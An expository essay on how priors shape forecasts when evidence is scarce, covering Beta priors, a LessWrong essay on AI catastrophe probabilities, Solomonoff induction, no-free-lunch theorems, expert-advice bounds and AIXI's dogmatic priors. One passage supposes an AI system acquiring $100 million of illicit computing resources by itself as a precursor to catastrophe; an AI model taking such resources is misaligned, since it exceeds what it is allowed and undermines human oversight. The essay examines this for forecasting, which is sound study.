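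For most practical questions, there isn't enough evidence to outweigh the prior. Suppose two forecasters want to estimate the annual risk of a disaster that has never happened. One starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior, which gives a 10% chance each year, and the other with a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gives 0.1%. After n years without the disaster, their estimates are 1/(10 + n) and 1/(1,000 + n).

| Years without the event | Estimate from Beta(1, 9) | Estimate from Beta(1, 999) | Ratio |
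|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.00099% | 1.01 |

The priors hardly matter after 100,000 years, but they still matter a great deal after 50. At that point, one forecaster will put the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 years at 46%, and the other will put it at 4.5%. A government would probably make quite different plans depending on which forecaster it believed.

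The 50 years without a disaster favour the optimist over the pessimist by about six to one, because the optimist would have given them a 95% chance in advance and the pessimist only 15%. But they provide almost no help in distinguishing between small risks. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 50 years without a disaster is 95.1%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.5%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, and raising it to 10 would take about 2,560 years without a disaster, however skilled the forecaster is at reading the record.

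The same difficulty is more extreme for one-off events. A particular merger or peace negotiation has only one outcome, so the forecaster has no earlier outcomes of the same event to learn from. The forecaster has to rely on cases that differ in some respects, or on knowledge of causes, and needs some prior view about how far each applies.

If the process changes over time, even a long record may contain little usable evidence. Suppose conditions shift quickly enough that a forecaster should give each year 10% less weight than the year after it. The whole record then never carries more weight than 10 current years, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. Even if the record went back forever and contained no disasters, the two forecasters would estimate annual risks of 5% and 0.1%, and more years without a disaster would not bring their estimates closer together.

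Nobody could look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so several authors have argued that a clean record misleads us about the risk of one, much as survivorship bias would. Thomas (2024) argues against this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. If he is right, years without such a disaster count as evidence in the usual way, but 50 of them still won't tell us much about a small risk.

### Catastrophes without precedent

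A forecaster with no past events to count need not depend on the prior, because other data may bear on the risk. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of an extinction-level asteroid impact, whose risk astronomers can estimate from the laws of motion and routine observations of the sky. The essay calls this probability "canonical" because these observations would bring any reasonable scientists to similar estimates. It argues that the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

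The essay's main argument uses two models of the world, one in which advanced AI ends in catastrophe and another in which institutions adapt and all is well. If both models predict everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Another uneventful year fits both models equally well, so it doesn't change the odds.

The essay also argues that the prior odds depend on the reasoner's conceptual framework, which it compares to a programming language in which some ideas take fewer symbols to express than others. A reasoner who gives shorter descriptions more weight could therefore consider catastrophe the simple default in one language and a contrived story in another. The length of the instructions for translating between the languages limits how far apart the two sets of odds can be, but only loosely. If the limit is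 20 bits, the odds can still differ by a factor of about a million.

New evidence might even move the frameworks' estimates in opposite directions. The essay imagines an AI company releasing a model that finds many unknown security flaws. Under one framework, this is a sign that capabilities are outpacing control, so the estimated risk goes up. Under another, it is a warning that will prompt regulators to act, so the estimated risk goes down. The essay concludes that the disagreement may keep fluctuating indefinitely rather than fade.

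A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior untouched, but the real ratio may not be 1. The essay mostly assumes that it is by choosing two models that fit the past perfectly. Its claim that a thousand years of safe AI would make no difference is too strong. A model with a 1% risk every year gives only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a thousand safe years, so observing them would nearly rule that model out. The essay has a good point about models that place the danger beyond some threshold nobody has yet crossed, because those models would survive the same evidence.

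The opposite updates also may not last. Two people can update in opposite directions only if "catastrophe" covers several more detailed hypotheses and they weight those differently, like the polling experts who disagreed about which candidate was stronger. In the security example, they disagree about whether frightening discoveries lead to regulation, and both can observe whether governments regulate. If each reasoner can also express the other's models using a translation of finite length, neither gives zero probability to anything the other allows. The merging theorem should then apply, although the catastrophe might happen before they agree.

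A commenter argued that the inhabitants of a planet that had never suffered a meteor strike could still use physics to work out that an approaching moon-sized meteor would probably kill them. The essay's author agreed, but said that people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The commenter also thought the everyday world contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question, and noted that people on both sides already argue from models of these things, which others challenge with further facts. That seems a fair description of the debates, but it doesn't show that the available facts are enough to settle them.

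The essay also raises a separate problem with definitions. Some people define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite period of observation could confirm that a loss is permanent. Any test that gives an answer in finite time will therefore misclassify some possible futures, and two forecasters who use different tests are forecasting different events. They could avoid most of this problem by choosing an outcome that anyone can check by a set date, but they would then be answering a narrower question.

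As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable precursor to catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. For instance, they might agree that catastrophe would follow only after an AI system had acquired $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Both camps would then treat each year in which this did or did not happen as evidence. This seems sensible, and it is also a concession that the likelihood ratio can differ from 1 if people look for the right things.

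### How far a few observations can go

Some people have claimed nearly the opposite, that a superintelligence would need very little data. Evaluating this claim requires some arithmetic. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so k bits multiply the odds by 2^k. A hypothesis with prior probability 2^−k therefore needs about k bits to reach even odds, and each further bit doubles the odds.

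In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million equally likely candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2^27 is about 134 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates would remain. Reaching 99% confidence in the right hypothesis takes about 34 bits.

The title of Yudkowsky's "Einstein's Arrogance" refers to a story about the 1919 eclipse expedition that tested general relativity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, he supposedly replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. (A commenter notes that no contemporary source records this.) Yudkowsky defends the reply by arguing that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence to single out the right equations from so many possibilities. It would be a strange coincidence,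 he argues, if Einstein had just enough evidence to think of the theory but not enough to be confident in it.

Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein might have reasoned the same way they did and been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that theorists don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if they proposed ten, he argued, the successful theorists must have had massive evidence, because luck could not explain such a high success rate.

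Yudkowsky's reply is a good argument that theorists don't guess at random, but it doesn't justify Einstein's confidence. If ten theories fail for every one that succeeds, the base rate of success is about 9%, and a theorist would need further evidence to get from there to near certainty. Einstein may well have had that evidence, since he had already succeeded with special relativity. Another commenter listed assumptions, such as conservation of energy and momentum and agreement with Newton's laws in ordinary conditions, that together leave Einstein's equations as almost the only option. Much of his evidence was therefore physics that he and others had already established, which had shaped his prior before any new observations.

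Yudkowsky goes further in *That Alien Message*, a short story about a civilisation in which people as intelligent as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes about four million bits, and a similar message arrives every ten years. By comparing the first few messages, scientists work out the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one.

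Yudkowsky acknowledges that a forecaster can't expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He adds that a bit gives no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated "across the probable worlds you imagine". The prior determines which worlds are probable before the bit arrives. Yudkowsky has in mind the universal prior, which gives simpler worlds more weight. This prior already favours the right kind of physics, so his superintelligence needs little data.

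The fewer observations an agent has, the more its confidence in a theory must depend on the prior. Suppose an agent has only 10 bits of evidence for a theory. That evidence raises a prior probability of 2^−27 to about 1 in 131,000, but it raises a prior of 2^−8 to 80%.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal agrees that the first few images would be very informative and might reveal that the apple is a moving object in three dimensions. But returns diminish quickly, because once the agent knows that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 21 adds hardly anything to the first 20.

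More frames don't help if the camera can't detect the relevant effects. In Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (Titotal gives about a tenth of this distance, apparently because of a slip in converting force to acceleration, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. A webcam would show the apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. To explain this with Newton's theory, the agent would have to suppose there was an enormous unseen mass below the picture. It could also suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

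Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's would be even harder. The classic evidence was a drift of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and a bend of less than a thousandth of a degree in starlight passing near the sun. Near the end, titotal reveals that the illustrations of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

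Titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Titotal takes him to mean that the agent would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the agent would be considering it. An agent that lists enough equations will include Einstein's, so Yudkowsky's weaker claim could well be true. But that claim matters little, because an agent can't rely on a theory for predictions while it is merely considering it among many others.

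In the comments on titotal's post, one commenter pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict almost the same force between ordinary objects, so observing that force doesn't favour either. The commenter thought Einstein's theory might be as simple as Newton's to an agent that found curved geometry as natural as we find flat space. Titotal thought Newton's was obviously simpler, but accepted that Einstein's could be simpler for someone who already knew the evidence for special relativity. If three frames of an apple can't separate the theories, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Under a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of description, a theory 10 bits shorter than the other would then remain about a thousand times as likely.

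### What extra computation can do

Two agents with the same data can differ in how well they use it, because no real agent knows everything its evidence implies. The gains from thinking longer can therefore be large, even though computation adds no information to the evidence and only works out what the data and the agent's existing knowledge already imply.

A more capable reasoner can think of more hypotheses, so it is less likely to divide its probability among a few that are all wrong. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but they couldn't update towards general relativity before anyone had thought of it. In 1915 Einstein calculated that it accounted for the discrepancy.

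More computing power also helps an agent work out what each hypothesis predicts. Someone asked for the millionth digit of pi will probably give each digit a 10% chance, but a computer can calculate the answer without observing anything. The person's 10% stands in for a calculation they haven't done, so more computing power removes the need for it. Predicting the roll of a fair die still requires a prior, however much computing power the agent has, because the missing information is about the world.

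Until it finishes a calculation, a reasoner with limited computing power still needs a starting probability. Kinney reads a formal theory of such reasoners by Garrabrant and colleagues as letting them assign any probability to a claim they can't check in a reasonable time, as long as nobody can exploit the inconsistency within that time. He is uneasy about basing decisions on probabilities chosen so freely. A forecaster with more computing power could check more claims, so it would have to choose fewer probabilities this way.

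More computation can reduce only the part of a forecaster's expected Brier score that comes from stating the wrong probability. Suppose the correct posterior is 30%, but a hurried forecaster overlooks an explanation and says 60%. Their expected score is 0.30, including a penalty of 0.09 for the error. More thought could bring the forecast to 30% and the score to 0.21, but getting below 0.21 requires new evidence. The 30% is correct only relative to a prior, so a forecaster with a different prior and unlimited computing power would calculate a different posterior just as accurately.

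This helps with an unresolved disagreement in the essay on unprecedented catastrophes. Its critic argued that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom. The author replied that this confused unlimited computation with unlimited discriminating data. Each seems right about different questions. If people disagree about how a fully specified algorithm would behave in specified conditions, a simulation could settle the matter without any new observations. If they disagree about which algorithms companies will build, or who will be in government when they do, the reasoner has to choose the starting conditions, and the million civilisations would reproduce whatever distribution it chose. Using everything known about companies and governments could make that distribution much better informed, but it wouldn't supply the facts that nobody has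 yet observed.

### Gathering new evidence

A forecaster can look for better data than it already has. Titotal's agent can't learn about gravity from a webcam, but an agent with a laboratory could repeat Henry Cavendish's eighteenth-century experiment, which detected the gravitational attraction between lead balls. The experiment is far more informative than extra video because the competing hypotheses predict different results for it.

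Forecasters can sometimes generate more data, which is probably the best reason to doubt that scarce data will always keep a highly capable forecaster dependent on its prior. A manufacturer that wants to know how often a component fails can run 100,000 components for a year instead of waiting 100,000 years, or heat them to make them age faster if it understands how heat affects them. A highly capable agent could run more of these tests, design them better and notice which existing records would answer a question. Where such tests are possible, the choice of prior might soon stop mattering.

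The agent can't run repeated tests for every question. It can test components in parallel, but next year's election will happen only once. It might run many small negotiations to learn how people bargain, but someone would still have to judge how closely these resemble a negotiation between two governments. Some tests take years, however skilled the experimenter, and the forecast may be due sooner.

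Choosing which test to run also requires a prior. *Less Evidence is Better* explains this with a guessing game in which a player identifies a number by asking yes-or-no questions. The best question is the one that splits the probability most evenly. If the answer is yes with probability p and no with probability q, the expected information in bits is:

−p log₂ p − q log₂ q

The expected information from a yes/no question is highest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. Suppose we are trying to identify a whole number from 1 to 100, and each is equally likely. Asking whether it is prime provides 0.81 bits, because 25 of the numbers are prime. Asking whether it is divisible by 7 provides 0.58 bits, because only 14 are, so the question about primes is better.

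Now suppose the player has reason to think that whoever chose the number picks a multiple of 7 half the time, with no preference among the multiples or among the other numbers. Asking about divisibility by 7 then provides a full bit, while asking about primes provides only 0.67. The best question has changed only because the prior has changed. A laboratory that can run only one of two experiments can use the same calculation to choose between them.

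A bad prior can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose testing a drug costs $10 million and a success would be worth $100 million. Someone who gives the drug a 20% chance expects a net gain of $10 million and runs the test. Someone who gives it a 5% chance expects to lose $5 million and, if they count only the immediate return, doesn't run it. If the true chance is 20%, the second person will never find out, and neither will any forecaster who relies on their records. The merging theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes the data keep arriving whatever the forecasters believe.

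An agent can reduce this risk by considering the value of what a test might teach it as well as the test's direct benefit. A test with a 5% chance of success could be worth running if success would reveal a whole family of promising drugs. But to value that information, the agent needs to assign some probability to the family's existence.

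## Can any predictor do without a prior?

Several results in machine learning and philosophy suggest that no learning method can work from data alone, without favoring some hypotheses in advance. If so, the probabilities an agent uses to choose its experiments depend partly on its starting point, although a forecaster can sometimes limit the harm from a bad one.

### Why data alone don't determine a forecast

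Suppose two switches control a lamp, and we have tried three of the four ways to set them.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | dark |
| off | on | dark |
| on | off | dark |
| on | on | ? |

There are 16 possible rules for the lamp, because it could be lit or dark at each of the four settings. Two of them fit what we have seen, one in which the lamp never lights and one in which it lights only when both switches are on. If we count these two rules equally, a guess of "lit" is right half the time, and so is a guess of "dark". This holds whatever the first three results are, so every way of guessing does equally well when we average over all 16 rules.

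This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem that the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The theorem covers yes-or-no classification problems of any size, provided we score a method only on examples outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this even to cross-validation, in which a researcher sets aside some data, tries several methods on it and picks the one that does best. By his argument, we have no more reason to trust this researcher than one who picks the method that does worst.

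In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert also describes a formula for how well a method performs. It compares the weight the method gives each possible rule, based on the data, with how likely that rule actually is. A method does well when the two match, so its success depends on assumptions that it can't get from the data.

Averaging over all 16 rules gives each rule the same weight. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) object that this is itself an assumption, and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Someone who spreads probability evenly over all sequences of 101 coin tosses will still give heads a 50% chance after seeing 100 heads in a row. A forecaster who instead spreads it evenly over all possible rates of heads, using a Beta(1, 1) prior, will give heads a chance of 101/102, or about 99%.

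Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a similar point by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A person who spreads probability evenly over all infinite sequences of coin tosses is certain that the share of heads will settle at one half and that no computer program could generate the sequence. These are strong opinions about the world, so it would be odd to call that person neutral.

Wolpert replied that for any two methods, each beats the other under equally many of the possible priors over rules, so anyone who uses a method must show that the real world favours it. But this argument takes another uniform average, this time over priors, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that Wolpert never justified it. They seem right that he has not shown all methods to be equally good.

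A weaker claim holds without any averaging. Any method that uses only data does badly on some problem where another such method does well. In the lamp problem, if the lamp lights when both switches are on, someone who always guesses "dark" will be wrong where someone who guesses "lit" will be right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every such method has an inductive bias. They suggest thinking of many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. We can then judge whether an algorithm uses the model well without having to show that the algorithm suits the universe in general.

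### Why simple guesses often work

Every predictor needs some inductive bias, but one bias might suit a great many problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simplicity is such a bias. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. At most 1 string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, and for 20 bits the figure is about 1 in 524,000. An average over all possible datasets therefore consists almost entirely of data with no pattern to learn, whereas real datasets usually compress well.

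To test how widely one bias could apply, the researchers turned each row from tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into an image, with one pixel for each column. They trained a small neural network designed for photographs to classify these images. The network performed well, even though its specialised design should have been a handicap because neighbouring pixels had no spatial relationship.

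In tests of language models, GPT-3 gave exponentially less probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas to generate them, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Untrained copies of GPT-2 with random settings were also more likely to produce simple, repetitive strings than complicated ones. Their design gave them something like a prior before they had seen any data, and training made the preference for simplicity stronger.

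Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind these language models, fail at some simple tasks because they do a limited amount of computation for each input. So the patterns a network learns easily are only roughly the ones with short descriptions. The evidence that real data are simple also comes from datasets people have already collected. Expecting the next dataset to be simple too is itself an inference from past cases, which raises an older philosophical problem.

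The simplest rule can also give the wrong prediction. For the lamp, that rule is that it never lights, but most people would bet on "lit" because nobody wires two switches to a lamp that never comes on. That bet relies on knowledge of lamps and electricians that isn't in the table.

### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed turning the preference for simplicity into a prior that would suit any problem. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin. A particular program that is ℓ bits long comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior gives a string x the probability that the computer's output will begin with x:

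M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program's length includes only the bits the computer reads before it finishes printing x. A 20-bit program adds as much to the sum as 1,024 programs of 30 bits. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the forecaster divides M(x1), the prior for x followed by a 1, by M(x). This amounts to applying Bayes' rule to every process a computer could simulate, with more weight on those with shorter programs.

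Suppose the data really do come from such a process, and that its shortest program is K bits long. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total squared difference between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones has a limit that depends on K. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. For yes-or-no forecasts, it says:

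expected total of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (K × ln 2)/2, plus a constant

The squared difference is also the penalty in the Brier score for stating the wrong probability. If K is 1,000 bits, the total penalty is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. Over a million forecasts, this averages less than 0.0004 each. But a forecaster could be badly wrong for the first few hundred forecasts and still stay within the bound, so it offers little assurance to somebody who has only ten cases to learn from.

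K also depends on the programming language or, in Solomonoff's terms, the reference machine. If a 1,000-bit translator lets one machine run programs written for another, switching machines can raise K by up to 1,000 bits and the limit on the total penalty by up to 347. This increase doesn't depend on the number of forecasts. But there is no limit on how long a translator may need to be, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

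*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for any short sequence, a machine can be designed to predict any continuation. It argues that this matters only while the sequence is short, and that a forecaster could avoid most of the problem by putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* supports the general idea with bounds that limit future errors to roughly the number of bits needed to describe the process to someone who already has the data so far, plus a correction.

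Adding all that knowledge would surely help with most scientific questions, but it wouldn't help a predictor choose between models that fit the knowledge equally well, like those in the essay on unprecedented catastrophes.

Two approaches to finding a natural machine that everyone could agree on have failed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to rate machines by how easily they could simulate one another. It failed because the ratings would have had to settle into a stable distribution, and none exists. Accepting only machines with a short translator from some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the standard.

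The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) goes further in *Solomonoff induction* and doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. Choosing a machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing the weights on a list of hypotheses, and the guarantee of eventual success comes from giving each one some weight. A prior that gave extra weight to a few complicated processes would have the same kind of guarantee, with different numbers.

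Sterkenburg also applies this to neural networks. He discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Functions that a common compression method could shorten came up more often. Sterkenburg thinks this is an interesting discovery about one particular bias, but he thinks calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior explains little. He would rather know which kinds of data the bias suits.

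### What no computer program can learn

Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs will eventually print the data seen so far, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to determine how close the estimate is.

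A better algorithm won't remove the difficulty, because of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any program that states probabilities for the next result in a sequence. Before each result, run the program, and then write down whichever result it thinks less likely. If it gives 50% to each, write down heads. Here is what happens to a forecaster who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on a coin's rate of heads:

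| Toss | Forecast of heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | heads |
| 2 | 67% | tails |
| 3 | 50% | heads |
| 4 | 60% | tails |
| 5 | 50% | heads |
| 6 | 57% | tails |

The results alternate forever. The forecaster counts only the total numbers of heads and tails, so it never detects this obvious pattern. Its Brier score is at least 0.25 on every toss, which is no better than always saying 50%.

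A better program would include alternation among its hypotheses. But Putnam's recipe works on that program too and produces a different sequence that the program can't predict. Since a computer can follow the recipe, some other program could predict the new sequence perfectly. So no single program can learn every pattern that a computer can generate.

Sterkenburg shows that a version of Putnam's argument still applies even if we allow predictors that a computer can only approximate. He also cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that defenders of Solomonoff's method can't say both that we should use computable approximations and that the choice of machine won't matter once there is enough data. Two computable approximations based on different machines may never come to agree, even on data from a computable process.

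An opponent in a game or a market who had a copy of a forecaster's program might use it to produce sequences like Putnam's, although these look contrived and natural patterns presumably don't arise that way. The argument also has a more general consequence, which *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out by measuring how long a predictor's program has to be.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n itself, where complexity is the length of the shortest program. Legg proved this even for predictors with unlimited data and computing time. To see why, suppose a 1,000-bit program could eventually learn every sequence that has a program of 2,000 bits or less. Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that defeats this predictor, using only a copy of the predictor and some short instructions. That sequence therefore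 has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, so the predictor should be able to learn it, which is a contradiction.

A simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. One that always predicts 0 will eventually predict correctly on any sequence that ends in all zeros, however complicated its beginning. But Legg also proved that there are sequences no simple predictor can learn. A predictor that learns one of these must start with information it can't get from watching the sequence.

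This suggests that a highly capable forecaster will bring more information to a new question than a weak one does. It could have learned much of that information from earlier data, as a trained language model has, rather than being built with it. What it learned earlier is still part of its prior relative to the new evidence.

### Learning from a panel of experts

If no method can learn everything, a forecaster might settle for doing about as well as the best method available. Prediction with expert advice takes this approach. The forecaster has a list of experts, who may be people, programs or simple rules, and gives each a starting weight. For each question, it states the weighted average of their probabilities. When the answer is known, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

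For example, suppose two experts start with equal weights and put the chance of rain at 90% and 50%. The forecaster says 70%. If it rains, the weights become 64% and 36%.

The main result uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. A forecaster who gave it 90% loses 0.11 nats, one who gave it 50% loses 0.69 and one who gave it 1% loses 4.6. An expert's total loss is minus the natural logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gave to all the actual outcomes.

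Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the experts' products, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their starting weights. The updating rule makes the forecaster's own product equal to:

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For any expert j, the forecaster's product is therefore at least wⱼPⱼ. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

forecaster's total loss ≤ expert j's total loss + ln(1/wⱼ)

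With 1,000 equally weighted experts, ln(1/w) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The forecaster's total log loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than that, however long the series. This is about the total log loss from ten forecasts of 50%. With a million experts, the limit is 13.8 nats.

The proof doesn't assume that any expert is right, that the outcomes are random or that the future will resemble the past. It holds even for a sequence built with Putnam's recipe to defeat the forecaster. The forecaster will do badly on that sequence, but so will every expert on its list.

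Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction would succeed, but he hoped to show that it would succeed if any method could. Schurz's theory of "meta-induction" develops this idea using results about expert advice. A meta-inductivist follows the prediction methods with the best track records. Schurz argues that this is justified without assuming anything about the world, because in the long run it does about as well as the best method the forecaster can observe. Ordinary induction has had a better record than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist has reason to use it.

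The starting weights do the same job as a prior, even though this is the best case for a predictor without one. The forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule, with each expert as a hypothesis, and its first probability depends entirely on the weights and the experts' forecasts. The main difference is that the weights need not express beliefs. A forecaster can give an expert a weight of one in a thousand without believing there is a one in a thousand chance that the expert is right, and the guarantee will still hold.

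The guarantee gives almost no protection on a one-off question. Suppose one expert in a thousand is certain that a peace negotiation will succeed and the others are certain it will fail. The forecaster gives success a probability of 0.1%. If the negotiation succeeds, the forecaster's loss exceeds the best expert's by 6.9 nats, the most the guarantee allows, and there are no later questions to spread that loss over.

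Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how someone draws up the list. If 999 of the experts are slightly different versions of the same economic model, that model dominates the early forecasts. Equal positive weights are also impossible on an infinite list, because the weights must add up to no more than 1, so a forecaster who includes every possible program has to favour some over others. Solomonoff's method gives a process of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K, which makes the maximum extra loss in the formula about K × ln 2. Solomonoff's bound then follows because the expected extra log loss on a yes-or-no forecast is at least twice the squared error.

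The choice of experts can matter more than their weights. Suppose expert A assigns 90% probability to what happens on each of 1,000 days, while expert B always says 50%. Conditions then change, and A assigns only 10% to what happens from then on. B needs another 365 days to make up A's lead, so a forecaster who began with equal weights will follow A for most of a year after A has become unreliable. After 1,365 days, A, B and the forecaster have each lost about 946 nats, while someone who switched from A to B when conditions changed would have lost 358.

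The forecaster could have added experts who follow A until a certain day and B afterwards. With one expert for each possible switching day in the first 10,000, all weighted equally, it would have finished within 9.2 nats of the person who switched at the right moment. But it would have had to decide in advance that such a switch might be worth considering, and that decision reflects a view about whether conditions can change.

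Forecasting with expert advice still requires a prior, but a forecaster who will answer many questions can choose it without much justification, as long as the list of experts includes a good one.

### When the forecaster also acts

These limits on the harm from a bad prior apply to a forecaster who sees the outcomes whatever it believes. An agent that has to act may, like the investor who never tested the drug, never see the evidence that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter showed that this can happen even to an ideal agent.

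AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It applies the universal prior to every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards are between 0 and 1. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is incomputable.

In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can pull either of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 each time and the right gives 0.9, but the agent has only ever pulled the left. Its prior assigns 99% probability to a world in which pulling the right lever permanently ends all rewards. It spreads the other 1% according to an ordinary universal prior, so every computable environment still has some weight.

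The agent calculates that pulling the right lever is worth at most 0.01 per turn on average, because it sees only a 1% chance of getting any reward if it does. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent keeps pulling it. Both parts of its prior make the same predictions about the left lever, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 after every pull, and the agent's estimate for the right lever will be the same after a million turns as it was at the start.

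A passive forecaster could have exactly the same prior and watch someone else pull both levers. The first payment from the right lever would rule out the frightening hypothesis, so the forecaster would correct a mistake that is permanent for the agent. The formula for expert advice limits the forecaster's total loss to ln 100 (4.6 nats) more than it would have lost with the ordinary universal prior.

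Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to it as long as the expected reward stays above a small threshold. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each correct guess about the next bit in a sequence. A dogmatic prior can make it guess right only a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not those of the actions it avoids.

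These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural, but there is still no accepted definition of a natural machine. In environments where an agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayesian agent that cares enough about the distant future will eventually behave almost optimally. If an agent cares only about its next reward, the threat of losing later ones has no effect, and AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences.

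The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes trying actions that look bad. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever machine defines its prior. To do this, it must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best action available there may earn almost nothing.

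Sometimes the frightening hypothesis is true, and an agent that explored every option would eventually touch a live cable. Greater intelligence doesn't help in Leike and Hutter's construction, because they designed the two hypotheses to agree about everything until the agent disobeys. Real dangers usually leave other evidence, so a capable agent that was afraid of the right lever could look at the wiring behind it or ask whether anyone had pulled it before.

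## Errors that come from searching many options

An agent that wrongly fears an option may never try it, and so never find out that it was wrong. Agents also tend to choose options that look better than they are. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if none of its estimates is biased.

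Suppose three investments are all worth zero, and we estimate each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so if we choose the investment with the highest estimate, we expect to gain 0.85 on average and actually gain nothing. With ten worthless investments, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

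*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that when we pick the option with the highest estimate, we don't underestimate it on average. Our pick's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So we overestimate our pick by at least as much as we overestimate the best option. Our estimate of the best option is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the error for our pick must average zero or more.

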